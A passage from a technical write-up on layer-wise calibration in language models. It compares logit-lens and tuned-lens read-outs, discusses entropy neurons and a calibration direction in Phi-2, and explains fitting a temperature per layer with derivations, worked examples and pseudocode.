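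The crossing doesn't explain the large improvement in AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter model, since AUROC depends only on how the layer ranks its predictions. It also doesn't fit the smaller Llama on multiple-choice questions in languages other than English, where the last layer was underconfident, with average confidence of 0.345 and accuracy of 0.412. If an earlier layer is better calibrated there, the simplest possibility is that it gives the final answer more probability than the last layer does.

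If so, the two sets of results may have a common cause. In Phi-2, the last three layers lowered average confidence by 27 points and brought it close to accuracy. A similar reduction in Llama could leave confidence about right in English but too low in languages where it was already lower. This is a conjecture, but plotting average confidence against depth for each language would test it.

### Trained probes on image networks

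The middle layers also appear to be the best calibrated in image networks. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the hidden layers of such networks. According to Joshi and colleagues, who contrast the study with their own, calibration error followed a U shape, falling towards the middle layers and rising again towards the output. Wang and Zhang attribute the rise to over-compression, meaning that the late layers discard too much of the information about the image.

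A middle layer with its own probe doesn't have to match a matrix designed for the last layer, which the logit lens requires. A late layer may also separate the training images almost perfectly, so its probe can become extremely confident in training and overconfident on new images. The paper's subtitle, *Over-compressed Representations Are Less Calibratable*, suggests that layers also differ in how well their confidence can be corrected. A layer could be poorly calibrated before correction but easy to correct, or the reverse.

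### How much of the disagreement remains

The two language-model studies are most comparable in their English results for Llama. Joshi and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and Zhou and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, with questions from the same benchmark. Both found the last layer well calibrated, but Joshi and colleagues found that ECE rose around layers 25 to 28, while Zhou and colleagues found that it declined steadily. Neither language nor architecture can explain this disagreement. The remaining differences are the definition of confidence, the normalisation, the version of the model and the prompt, which contained eight worked examples in Zhou and colleagues' study and none in the other.

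The choice of candidate set could by itself remove the rise in ECE. At layer 28, Phi-2's average confidence was 0.772 and its accuracy was 0.442. Suppose this confidence is rescaled over the four letters, and the letters together hold only half of the layer's total probability. Without rescaling, average confidence would be about 0.39, and the layer would look slightly underconfident. ECE could then fall steadily as the letters' share of the probability grows towards the output.

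The Phi-2 figures suggest that Joshi and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to cover only the answer letters. They report an average confidence of 0.96 at layers where the model's accuracy was still near chance. That would be surprising if the probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, because Singh and colleagues often found ordinary words ranked highest in the middle layers. But the underconfidence on TruthfulQA hints that Joshi and colleagues did not rescale, so the question remains open.

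Zhou and colleagues used the same definitions for every language, so definitions can't explain the difference they found between English and other languages. That difference is probably real, at least for the larger Llama, but it may depend partly on the answer format if a model reading Chinese or Hindi puts more probability on tokens other than the four answer letters. Zhou and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice tests with two other scoring methods, but the results they report compare languages only at the output, not across layers.

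The image networks differ from the language models in architecture, task and read-out, so their U shape doesn't contradict the logit-lens curves. Training a probe on every layer of Phi-2 and scoring the probes on the same MMLU questions would test whether changing the read-out alone can reverse the trend.

### Guessing, overconfidence and underconfidence

A high ECE at an intermediate layer can reflect different problems. At layers 20 to 22, Phi-2 has no useful answers yet. Its accuracy is 21.4 or 21.5 per cent at all three, which is too far below 25 per cent to be chance on 3,018 questions. Most likely, the read-out gives the same letter almost every time, and that letter is correct for about 21 per cent of the questions. An even shuffle of the options would have made each letter correct about 25 per cent of the time, so the shuffle may not have applied to these questions. Lowering the confidence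 to 0.21 throughout would nearly eliminate the calibration error without making the answers more useful.

Layer 28 is also badly overconfident, but its answers are about as accurate as the final ones (44.2 per cent against 44.6). A correction would be useful here, because stopping the model at this layer would lose almost no accuracy but leave the average confidence 33 points too high.

Underconfidence calls for the opposite adjustment, a temperature below 1, which raises the confidence. The final layer of the smaller Llama needs this on Japanese questions, where 92 per cent of its correct answers had a confidence below 0.5. The same layer can need different adjustments in different languages. Zhou and colleagues report that in Yoruba this final layer had an average confidence of 0.294 and an accuracy of 0.274, so it was slightly overconfident.

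## Why confidence and accuracy diverge before the last layer

In Phi-2, accuracy had nearly reached its final value by layer 26, but most of the remaining overconfidence disappeared only in the last three layers. There are three main explanations. The training loss may do nothing to keep the earlier layers' probabilities accurate. The logit lens may give misleading results for vectors that aren't yet in their final form. Or the last layers may adjust confidence separately from the answer. All three could be true, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

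### A training loss that scores only the output

Language models learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the next token, which depends on the final layer's probabilities. Suppose that, in some context, token i comes next with a true frequency of π_i. The expected loss of a prediction p is then

L(p) = −Σ_i π_i log p_i

and it is smallest when p equals π. Take a choice between two tokens, one of which is right 70 per cent of the time. Giving that token a probability of 0.7 costs 0.61 on average, against 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. Training therefore pushes the final layer towards calibrated probabilities, at least on text that resembles the training data.

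Training adjusts the weights of earlier layers only according to their effect on the final output, so it doesn't directly train those layers to be calibrated. If layer 20's logits were three times too large under the logit lens and the later layers always compensated, the loss would be no higher than if layer 20's logits were the right size. Wen and Feng suggest that this is why shallow layers often give high confidence to wrong tokens.

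This explanation of miscalibration is a conjecture. Wen and Feng did not test it directly by training the same model with and without an extra loss on its intermediate layers and comparing those layers' calibration. They illustrate the problem with tokens from one generated blog post that only the deep layers got right. Choosing tokens this way guarantees that the shallow layers are wrong on them, and a few confident errors don't establish miscalibration. They also read the layers through trained heads, so the read-out in their example did have its own training signal.

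A missing training signal also doesn't explain the direction of the error, since unchecked confidence could be too low as easily as too high. Phi-2's intermediate layers were overconfident on MMLU but often underconfident on TruthfulQA. The missing signal probably explains why training doesn't correct the errors, but something else must cause them.

### Intermediate vectors in a different form

The logit lens treats a vector from layer 20 as if it encoded a prediction in the same way as a vector from the last layer. Belrose and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can fail.

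One problem is that the lens sets the contributions of all remaining layers to zero, although their average may be far from zero. If the last 12 layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the unembedding matrix is suited to states that include that vector. Leaving it out shifts the logits by the same amount on every question. Suppose a layer has no preference among four options, but the missing vector would have lowered C's logit by 4 relative to the others. The lens then picks C every time, with a confidence among the four of

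e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3) = 0.95

A missing average could explain Phi-2's results at layers 20 to 22, where the read-out was very confident but probably gave the same letter almost every time. No one appears to have tested this explanation.

The other problem is that the coordinates change with depth. Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer, which records how the entries of its hidden states vary together. These matrices tended to be less similar the further apart the layers were, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. In Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, two entries with enormous variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Without those two entries, the matrices changed smoothly across layers.

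Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns an affine map for each layer, which means a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix A_l translates the state into the final layer's coordinates. At the start of training, A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, so the tuned lens and the logit lens agree. Training then changes A_l and b_l to bring the read-out's distribution q closer to the final layer's distribution p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

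KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The model stays frozen, and training the maps for every layer takes less than an hour on eight GPUs.

The tuned lens's map is trained to match the final layer's prediction rather than the true next token. This makes the map less likely to learn facts about the text that the model itself hasn't learned. It also means the tuned lens will tend to copy the final layer's calibration, good or bad.

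To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, both for the final layer and for each earlier layer's read-out. They then computed the KL divergence between the final layer's averages and each earlier layer's. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens about one sixteenth of the probability that the final layer gives them, on a geometric average weighted towards the tokens the final layer favours. For comparison, the same divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens.

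The tuned lens also had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model from the same developers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so a value of 20 is as bad as guessing evenly among 20 tokens. High perplexity at an early layer can mean either that the layer has little information about the next token or that the lens decodes that information poorly. Both lenses start from the same hidden state, so the difference between them comes mostly from how well they decode it.

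A trained map could still pick up patterns that the model never uses. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the tuned lens. They erased each direction from the model's hidden states by fixing the component along it at its average value, then measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction strongly influenced the lens but had little effect on the model.

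In Pythia 12B, each layer's map worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers as on its own. The loss from applying a map to another layer grew as the two layers' covariance matrices became less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78), as one would expect if the coordinates drift gradually.

Later evidence is more mixed. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens on language models that take images as input, at the positions that hold pieces of the image. Averaged over layers, the share of positions with an interpretable read-out rose by 1.8 percentage points for one pairing of language model and image encoder, and fell for the other three. This counts against the tuned lens as a general tool, but it is weaker evidence about how the lens performs on text. The lenses were trained on about 1.15 million image tokens, whereas Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million text tokens. A model may also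 have had little training in predicting what follows a piece of an image, in which case the final layer's distribution there would be a poor target for the lens. In addition, a person may be able to interpret a token even if its probability is poorly calibrated.

Unreadable output from the logit lens doesn't establish a mismatch between a layer's representation and the unembedding matrix. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) decoded the intermediate layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct while the model wrote commands for software tools. In its examples, layers 5 and 15 gave apparently random fragments of code and foreign scripts, while layers 25 and 31 gave words related to the request. Layer 15 may not have represented a command yet, or it may have represented one in a form the unembedding matrix couldn't decode.

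Experiments have shown that the mismatch exists and distorts the logit lens in several model families. The evidence supports a role in calibration error but doesn't yet show it, because Belrose and colleagues measured bias and perplexity, not ECE. Perplexity can improve because a read-out ranks tokens better or because its confidence is more appropriate. Training a tuned lens on Phi-2 and recomputing ECE at layers 20 to 31 would test this role much more directly. If the overconfidence at layer 28 disappeared, the overconfidence would be hard to attribute to the layer's own computation.

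### Entropy neurons

The last layer can lower the model's confidence without changing its answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a small group of neurons does this. Each neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of a feed-forward network. It adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

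Entropy neurons have unusually large output weights that barely affect the logits directly. This is puzzling because training normally includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should shrink any that serve no purpose.

Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix finds a set of perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that direction. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the singular values drop to almost zero at around the 755th, so a vector along one of the last dozen or so has almost no effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues call these last directions an effective null space, and they found that entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

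These neurons still affect the output because the final normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector, including the part in the null space. Let h be the residual vector without the neurons' contribution, n that contribution, and d the number of entries. Ignoring the centring step and the learned shift, and treating the learned scale as part of W_U, the logits without and with the neurons are

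z = √d W_U h / ‖h‖

z′ = √d W_U (h + n) / ‖h + n‖

Because W_U n is close to zero, the numerator hardly changes while the divisor grows. If n is perpendicular to h, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length, and

z′ ≈ z / √(1 + r²), where r = ‖n‖ / ‖h‖

This has the same effect as a temperature of T = √(1 + r²). When the addition is √3 times as long as the original vector, the length doubles and every logit halves, so T = 2. For the toy logits of 2, 1 and 0, additions of different lengths have these effects:

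| Length of addition relative to h | Equivalent temperature | Top-one confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| √3 | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.44 |

The match with temperature scaling is only approximate in models whose normalisation has a learned shift, because the shift adds a constant to the logits that doesn't shrink with the rest. If h already has a large component in the null space, an addition that cancels part of it shortens the vector and raises confidence instead of lowering it. The neurons' activity also changes from one token to the next, whereas a fitted temperature is the same for every prediction.

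To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed on ordinary web text. They repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value, which blocks any effect that works through the vector's length. This made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons.

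The normalisation accounted for about 80 per cent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, may explain some of this variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, and found that the version trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space.

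One neuron in GPT-2 Small shows how this regulation can affect the loss. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. The neuron therefore hedges the model's predictions, slightly raising the loss when they are correct and reducing it when they are confidently wrong.

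The neuron's effect was greatest on repeated text, where a model can become very confident by copying earlier text. On the second copy of a 100-token passage, suppressing the neuron reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. In natural text with shorter repeated phrases, the reduction was up to 20%.

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token frequency neurons, which act late in the model and raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies in text. Unlike a temperature, these neurons can change the order of the candidates as well as the gaps between them.

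### How much of the late correction this explains

An intermediate read-out excludes the last layer's effect on confidence. In Phi-2, the last layer lowered average confidence from 0.676 to 0.504. If a typical question has one favoured answer and three equally unlikely alternatives, this drop requires a temperature of about 1.6. By the formula above, entropy neurons could produce it by together adding a vector about 1.3 times as long as the existing one. Measuring the length of Phi-2's residual stream inside and outside the null space would show whether they add close to that much.

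Final-layer neurons can't explain the whole correction, because Phi-2's confidence was already falling in the two layers before. Similar neurons in those layers might be responsible, since anything they add to the null space stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons only in the last layer, and mostly on web text, not multiple-choice questions. Their experiments show that neurons in the last layer regulate confidence. The timing and the strong entropy neurons in Phi-2 support the idea that this regulation causes the fall in ECE on MMLU, but no experiment has yet linked the two.

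Joshi and colleagues tried to test the link between the null space and calibration by rebuilding Phi-2's unembedding matrix without the smallest 5, 10 and 15 per cent of its singular values. They then recomputed accuracy and calibration at every layer. Accuracy stayed almost the same, and expected calibration error (ECE) changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others at the middle layers. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, fluctuated more. They concluded that the null space has a limited but real role in calibration.

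This test could not have detected an effect that works through normalisation. Entropy neurons act on the length of the vector, and the normalisation has already divided by that length before the unembedding matrix comes in. Let Ŵ_U be the matrix without its smallest singular values. Then

Ŵ_U (h + n) / ‖h + n‖ ≈ W_U h / ‖h + n‖ ≈ W_U (h + n) / ‖h + n‖

so removing those values leaves the logits almost unchanged, however strongly the neurons have lowered them. In the example with √3, the logits would still be half their original size and the equivalent temperature would still be 2.

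Removing the null-space component from the residual stream before the normalisation would undo the effect and bring the temperature back to 1. Holding the divisor fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did, would also undo it. Joshi and colleagues established that the smallest singular values contribute little to calibration directly through the logits. This is expected of an effective null space, so their result doesn't count against entropy neurons.

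### The calibration direction

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that the model might use to correct its confidence. With A_i for the stream after layer i, they took the change made by each of Phi-2's last three layers, scaled it to length 1, and averaged the results:

ĉ = (c_29 + c_30 + c_31) / 3, where c_i = (A_i − A_(i−1)) / ‖A_i − A_(i−1)‖

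They then added a multiple of ĉ to the stream while the model was running. ECE fell and accuracy did not suffer. A direction computed from the humanities questions also improved calibration on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. It wasn't confined to the null space, so Joshi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a different mechanism from that of entropy neurons. (An appendix describes the direction differently, as the product of linear probes aligned with calibration error, so it isn't entirely clear which version they used for the results.)

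The experiment shows that adding a fixed vector can improve Phi-2's calibration, but the reason is unclear. The vector ĉ resembles, by construction, the average contribution of the last three layers. Adding it earlier supplies part of what the logit lens leaves out, much as b_l does in the tuned lens. A mismatch in coordinates may therefore explain the improvement without a special direction that controls confidence.

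The added vector might lower confidence only because it makes the residual stream longer, which causes the normalisation to shrink the logits. Phi-2 was overconfident at every late layer on the science questions, so almost any change that lowered its confidence without changing its answers would have reduced ECE there. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the improvement depends on the vector's direction.

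Similar directions gave no consistent improvement in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B. Yet ECE falls over the last layers in all of these models, so a single fixed direction is unlikely to be the general cause of the late correction. The last layers of these three models may make changes that vary more from question to question, which would make the average change a poor substitute for the individual ones. Comparing c_29, c_30 and c_31 across individual questions in each model would test this.

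## Fitting a temperature to one layer

A researcher can correct a layer's confidence without knowing why it is wrong, using only a set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues fitted temperatures to the final outputs of their classifiers. The same procedure works for an intermediate layer of a language model, but it requires a few more decisions beforehand.

### The procedure

1. Fix the read-out, the candidate set and the target.
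2. Run the model on every question in the calibration set. At each layer, save the candidates' logits and note which candidate is correct.
3. For one layer, find the T that minimises the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct candidates.
4. Freeze that T.
5. Apply it to the same layer's logits on a separate test set, and measure calibration there.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each of the other layers.

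With z_i for the logits on question i and y_i for its correct candidate, step 3 minimises

NLL(T) = −(1/n) Σ_i log softmax(z_i / T)[y_i]

A simple grid search is enough:

```
grid = 200 temperatures from 0.05 to 20, evenly spaced on a log scale
for each layer l:
    Z, y = calibration logits of layer l, correct candidates
    for each T in grid:
        nll[T] = average of -log softmax(Z / T)[y]
    T_fit[l] = the T with the lowest nll
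    flag layer l if T_fit[l] is the first or last value in grid
for each layer l:
    P = softmax(test logits of layer l / T_fit[l])
    report accuracy, NLL and ECE of P
```

The choices in step 1 can reverse the effect of a temperature. In the earlier example, layer 20 gave B a rescaled probability of 0.67 and A, the final layer's answer, 0.17. Raising T to 2 lowers B to 0.45 and raises A to 0.23. This lowers top-one confidence but raises the probability of the final layer's answer, which is the confidence that Zhou and colleagues track.

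In step 2, the logits for four letters per question take up almost no space. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 32 layers and 1,000 questions gives 1.6 billion logits, so it takes less space to save the hidden states and recompute the logits one layer at a time.

Saving rounded probabilities instead of logits is risky because rounding can turn small probabilities into 0, which has no finite logarithm. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, recalibrated Laya, a model that gives a probability to each option in a list supplied by the user. Their probabilities were rounded to four decimal places, and in 99 per cent of the questions with eleven or more options, at least one option had a probability of exactly 0. They had to replace the zeros with a small number, and the fitted temperature depended heavily on the number they chose. It was 4.20 with 10⁻⁹,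 2.84 with 10⁻⁶ and 2.25 with 5 × 10⁻⁵. An early layer may give all four answer letters probabilities below 0.00005, and rounding to four decimal places would then set them all to 0 and lose the differences between them.

Fitting a single temperature takes few labelled examples. Khan and Misri grouped their questions by type and number of options and fitted one temperature per group. With 10 labelled questions per group, the average ECE across groups fell from 0.143 to 0.089, and with 320 it fell to 0.078. The average ECE was about the same on the questions used for fitting (0.074) as on questions left out at random (0.073), so overfitting was negligible. When they left out a whole dataset, the average ECE was 0.099, which is probably a better guide to performance on new material.

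Choosing the best of 32 fitted layers requires a third set of questions, separate from the calibration and test sets, just as Zhou and colleagues used validation questions to choose their layers.

One can also fit all layers together. Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, trained linear probes on the intermediate blocks of image classifiers and combined their logits with those of the final layer:

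z = Σ_k β_k z_k

The weights β_k, numbering at most 20, were fitted by minimising NLL on held-out images. If every weight except the last is zero, the method is ordinary temperature scaling of the final layer. The combined prediction was more accurate and better calibrated than temperature scaling of the final layer alone. But 1/β_k is not the temperature that would calibrate block k by itself, because each weight also depends on what the other blocks contribute.

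### Why the search has one answer

The mathematics is simpler in terms of the inverse temperature, β = 1/T. For one question with logits z_j and correct candidate y, the NLL is

ℓ(β) = log Σ_j exp(β z_j) − β z_y

Let p_j = exp(β z_j) / Σ_k exp(β z_k) be the scaled probabilities. The derivative of the first term is

Σ_j z_j exp(β z_j) / Σ_k exp(β z_k) = Σ_j p_j z_j = E_p[z]

which is the average logit when each candidate counts in proportion to its scaled probability. The slope of the NLL is therefore

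ℓ′(β) = E_p[z] − z_y

For the second derivative, note that p_j changes with β at the rate p_j (z_j − E_p[z]). This gives

ℓ″(β) = Σ_j p_j z_j (z_j − E_p[z]) = E_p[z²] − (E_p[z])² = Var_p(z)

A variance is never negative, so each question's NLL is convex in β, as is the average over questions. If at least one question has unequal logits, the average is strictly convex and has at most one minimum.

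Guo and colleagues describe the fit as a one-dimensional convex problem, which is true for β. But as T rises, the NLL levels off towards log K, where K is the number of candidates, so a curve with a minimum at a finite T can't be convex in T throughout. It still falls to a single lowest point and then rises, which is enough for most search methods. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of language models on altered French inputs, tries 201 temperatures and then refines the best one by ternary search, which repeatedly discards a third of the remaining interval. The machine-learning library scikit-learn uses Brent's method, another standard search method.

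At the minimum, the slope averaged over the calibration set is zero. Mattei and Loureiro put this condition in terms of the NLL itself. The scaled model's NLL for candidate j is log Σ_k exp(β z_k) − β z_j, so on each question

observed NLL − expected NLL = β (E_p[z] − z_y) = β ℓ′(β)

The expected NLL is −Σ_j p_j log p_j, the entropy of the scaled probabilities. It is what the NLL would average if the correct answers occurred with those probabilities. At the best temperature, the observed and expected NLL are equal when averaged over the calibration set. If the observed NLL is higher, the slope is positive and β should fall, which raises the temperature.

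### A worked example

Every question has two options, and the layer always gives one of them a logit 3 higher than the other. Its top-one confidence is then 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 0.953 on every question, but only 70 per cent of its answers are correct.

The correct option has a probability of 0.953 when the layer is right and 0.047 when it is wrong, so the observed NLL is

0.7 × (−ln 0.953) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.047) = 0.949

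The expected NLL is only 0.191. For the two to match, the scaled confidence must be 0.70. This requires 3/T = ln(0.7/0.3), so

T = 3 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 3.54

| T | Confidence | Observed NLL | Expected NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 1.802 | 0.017 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.949 | 0.191 | 0.253 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.651 | 0.475 | 0.118 |
| 3.54 | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.663 | 0.078 |

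The fit lowers NLL from 0.949 to 0.611 and ECE from 0.253 to 0, but it can't help identify wrong answers, because every answer still has the same confidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) reports a similar case, in which one method for judging whether an AI agent has completed its task looked well calibrated but separated successes from failures little better than chance.

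Even on this simple problem, Newton's method can produce a negative β, which reverses the ranking of the options. The method divides the slope by the second derivative to choose its next step. At β = 1 the slope is 0.758 and the second derivative is 0.407, so the step would move β from 1 to −0.86. Searching between two positive limits avoids this.

The second derivative also shows how precisely the data determine β. If the scaled probabilities are right, the standard error of β is about 1 / √(n ℓ″). In the example, ℓ″ is 9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.89 at the minimum, so with 100 questions β is 0.28 ± 0.07. One standard error either way corresponds to temperatures of 2.8 and 4.8. The confidence varies proportionally less than the temperature over this range, falling from 0.74 to 0.65.

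The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the temperatures that Phi-2's layers would need on the MMLU science questions. Assume that every question has one favoured letter and three equally unlikely ones, that a layer's logits are spread equally widely on every question, and that the four probabilities sum to 1. For a layer with average confidence c and accuracy a,

T = ln(3c / (1 − c)) / ln(3a / (1 − a))

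With the averages that Joshi and colleagues report, this gives:

| Layer | Accuracy | Average confidence | Estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.322 | 0.759 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 0.398 | 0.744 | 3.2 |
| 26 | 0.436 | 0.725 | 2.5 |
| 28 | 0.442 | 0.772 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.452 | 0.676 | 2.0 |
| 31 | 0.446 | 0.504 | 1.3 |

Temperatures fitted to real logits would differ from these estimates, because real logits vary from question to question. But the estimates suggest that a temperature fitted to the last layer would correct only a small part of the overconfidence at layer 24. At layers 20 to 22, where accuracy was slightly below 25 per cent, the formula gives a negative T.

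### When the best temperature is zero or infinite

If the layer makes no errors on the calibration set, the correct candidate always has the highest logit. E_p[z] is then below z_y at every finite β (ignoring ties), so the slope is always negative and NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero. The fit would give every answer a confidence of 1.

Mattei and Loureiro point out that a fitted temperature T of zero is correct if the model never makes mistakes, but that a calibration set that is too small is the more likely explanation. A language model's intermediate layers usually make many errors when the target is the true answer. A calibration set is more likely to contain no errors when the target is the final layer's prediction. The final layer always agrees with itself, so its best T is zero by construction. A layer just below it might agree with it 99 per cent of the time, and a calibration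 set of 100 questions would then have a 37 per cent chance of containing no disagreement.

Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T ≥ 1 as one remedy, but this prevents scaling from raising confidence even in underconfident layers that need it. Smoothing is more flexible. A simple version adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to the calibration set. If the layer in the worked example had answered all 20 questions correctly, its smoothed accuracy would be 21/22 and the fitted temperature would be 3 / ln 21 = 0.99, which would leave its confidence almost unchanged.

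The opposite failure depends on the slope at β = 0, where all K candidates have equal probability. There E_p[z] is simply the mean of the candidates' logits, so the slope, averaged over questions, is

mean candidate logit − mean logit of the correct candidate

If the slope of NLL at β = 0 is zero or positive, convexity means that NLL cannot fall as β increases from zero. NLL then improves or stays level as T grows without limit, so no finite temperature is best. A finite optimum requires the correct candidate's logit to exceed the mean candidate logit on average.

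*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves this condition for targets that are themselves probabilities, and the slope at zero has the same form for ordinary labels. With ordinary labels, a unique best temperature needs both at least one error in the calibration set and a correct candidate that scores above the mean on average. Mattei and Loureiro state that one error is enough, but if accuracy in the two-option example were 40 per cent, the formula would give T = 3 / ln(0.4/0.6) = −7.4, and no positive T would be best.

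Early layers can easily fail the second condition. Phi-2's layer 20 had an accuracy of only 0.214. If it gave the same letter every time, with the other three tied at a logit g lower, the correct letter's logit would average 0.214g above the tied value, while the mean of all four logits would be 0.25g above it. Fitting would then raise T without limit, and confidence would approach 0.25 on every question, which is reasonable for a layer that has no answer yet.

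Luo and colleagues encountered the same pressure towards high temperatures when fitting T without labels. Instruction-tuned models are often more overconfident than the pretrained models they come from, so one can fit T by matching the tuned model's probabilities to the pretrained model's. An earlier method used only the questions on which the two models chose the same option, because the disagreements could drive T too high. Luo and colleagues included the disagreements with smaller weights, which depended on how strongly the pretrained model and several others supported the tuned model's choice. Across 12 models on medical exam questions, average ECE was 0.319 before correction, 0.067 with agreements only and 0.051 with the weighted disagreements included.

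The same approach would work for an intermediate layer, with the final layer's probabilities as the target. It would need no labels, but the result would tend to inherit the final layer's calibration errors, as the tuned lens does.

Many researchers restrict T to a range. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* uses 0.05 to 200, which is wide enough for almost any purpose. Laya's software uses a much narrower range, 0.5 to 5. Khan and Misri found that 25 of 30 retrained versions of Laya had a stored temperature of exactly 5 for multiple-choice questions. When the stored value is at the limit, we can't tell whether the best temperature was 5.1, 50 or infinite. For questions with eleven or more options, the original model's stored temperature was 0.1006, which the software raised to the lower limit of 0.5, whereas Khan and Misri's own fit implied 2.10.

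Restricting the temperature to a range prevents absurd values, but it can also hide a failed fit. The pseudocode flags any temperature at the edge of the grid because, for an early layer, "no finite optimum" is more informative than "T = 200".

### Temperatures for different candidate sets

A temperature of 1.5 may be a mild correction for four answer letters and an enormous one for the full vocabulary. Suppose a layer's top token is 14 logits above 50,000 others, all equal. Its confidence is

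e¹⁴ / (e¹⁴ + 50,000) = 0.96

At T = 1.5 the gap shrinks to 9.33 logits, and confidence falls to

e^9.33 / (e^9.33 + 50,000) = 0.18

Each of the other 50,000 tokens still has a tiny probability, but together these probabilities now add up to 82 per cent. If the candidates are only the top token and three others, confidence at T = 1.5 remains above 0.999.

The fitted temperatures differ just as much. If the top token is correct 70 per cent of the time and the logits are the same on every question, the best temperature with K candidates is

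T = 14 / ln(0.7 (K − 1) / 0.3)

The fitted temperature is 1.20 for the full vocabulary and 7.19 for four options. Both bring confidence to exactly 0.70 for the same layer and hidden states. Someone who compared the two temperatures might conclude that the layer is nearly calibrated in one study and badly overconfident in another.

Temperatures aren't directly comparable between two-option and four-option datasets either, or between different kinds of scores. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* scores each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. For long answers, averaging can make the gaps between candidates much smaller than summing would, and smaller gaps need a lower temperature.

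It is safer to compare layers by how the temperature changes their confidence, for instance by their average confidence before and after fitting. Comparing the temperatures themselves requires using the same candidate set for every layer.

### NLL and top-one confidence

In the worked example, minimising NLL made average confidence equal to accuracy. With more than two candidates, the two can differ, because NLL depends on the probability of the correct candidate even when another candidate has the highest probability.

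The toy logits of 2, 1 and 0 show how large the effect can be. Assume that every question has these logits and that the top candidate is correct half the time. The only thing that varies is which of the other two candidates is correct in the remaining cases:

| Second correct | Third correct | T with lowest NLL | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.20 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25% | 2.60 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
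| 10% | 40% | 6.64 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The layer's accuracy and logits are the same in every row, but the fitted temperature leaves it overconfident in the first row and underconfident in the other two. A single temperature adjusts the probabilities of all three candidates, and here the value that best fits the full distribution isn't the one that best fits the top candidate. A temperature of 2.08 would bring confidence to 0.50 in every row, but fitting by NLL would give that value only if the second candidate were correct about 31 per cent of the time and the third about 19 per cent.

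Two-option questions have a related problem when the logit gaps vary. The condition for minimum NLL then requires the average of

gap × (confidence − outcome)

to be zero, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Questions with large gaps count for more. Take 100 questions like those in the worked example and add one wrong answer with a gap of 30. The best temperature rises from 3.54 to 7.3, and confidence on the original 100 questions falls to 0.60, although 70 of them are correct. A few extreme errors at an intermediate layer could distort its temperature in the same way.

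Khan and Misri provide a real example. Before correction, the average confidence over their 1,065 questions was only 0.027 above accuracy. They fitted one temperature to the whole set by minimising NLL and got 2.43. This raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, mainly because two large groups of questions needed opposite corrections, which no single temperature could provide.

### Other fitting criteria

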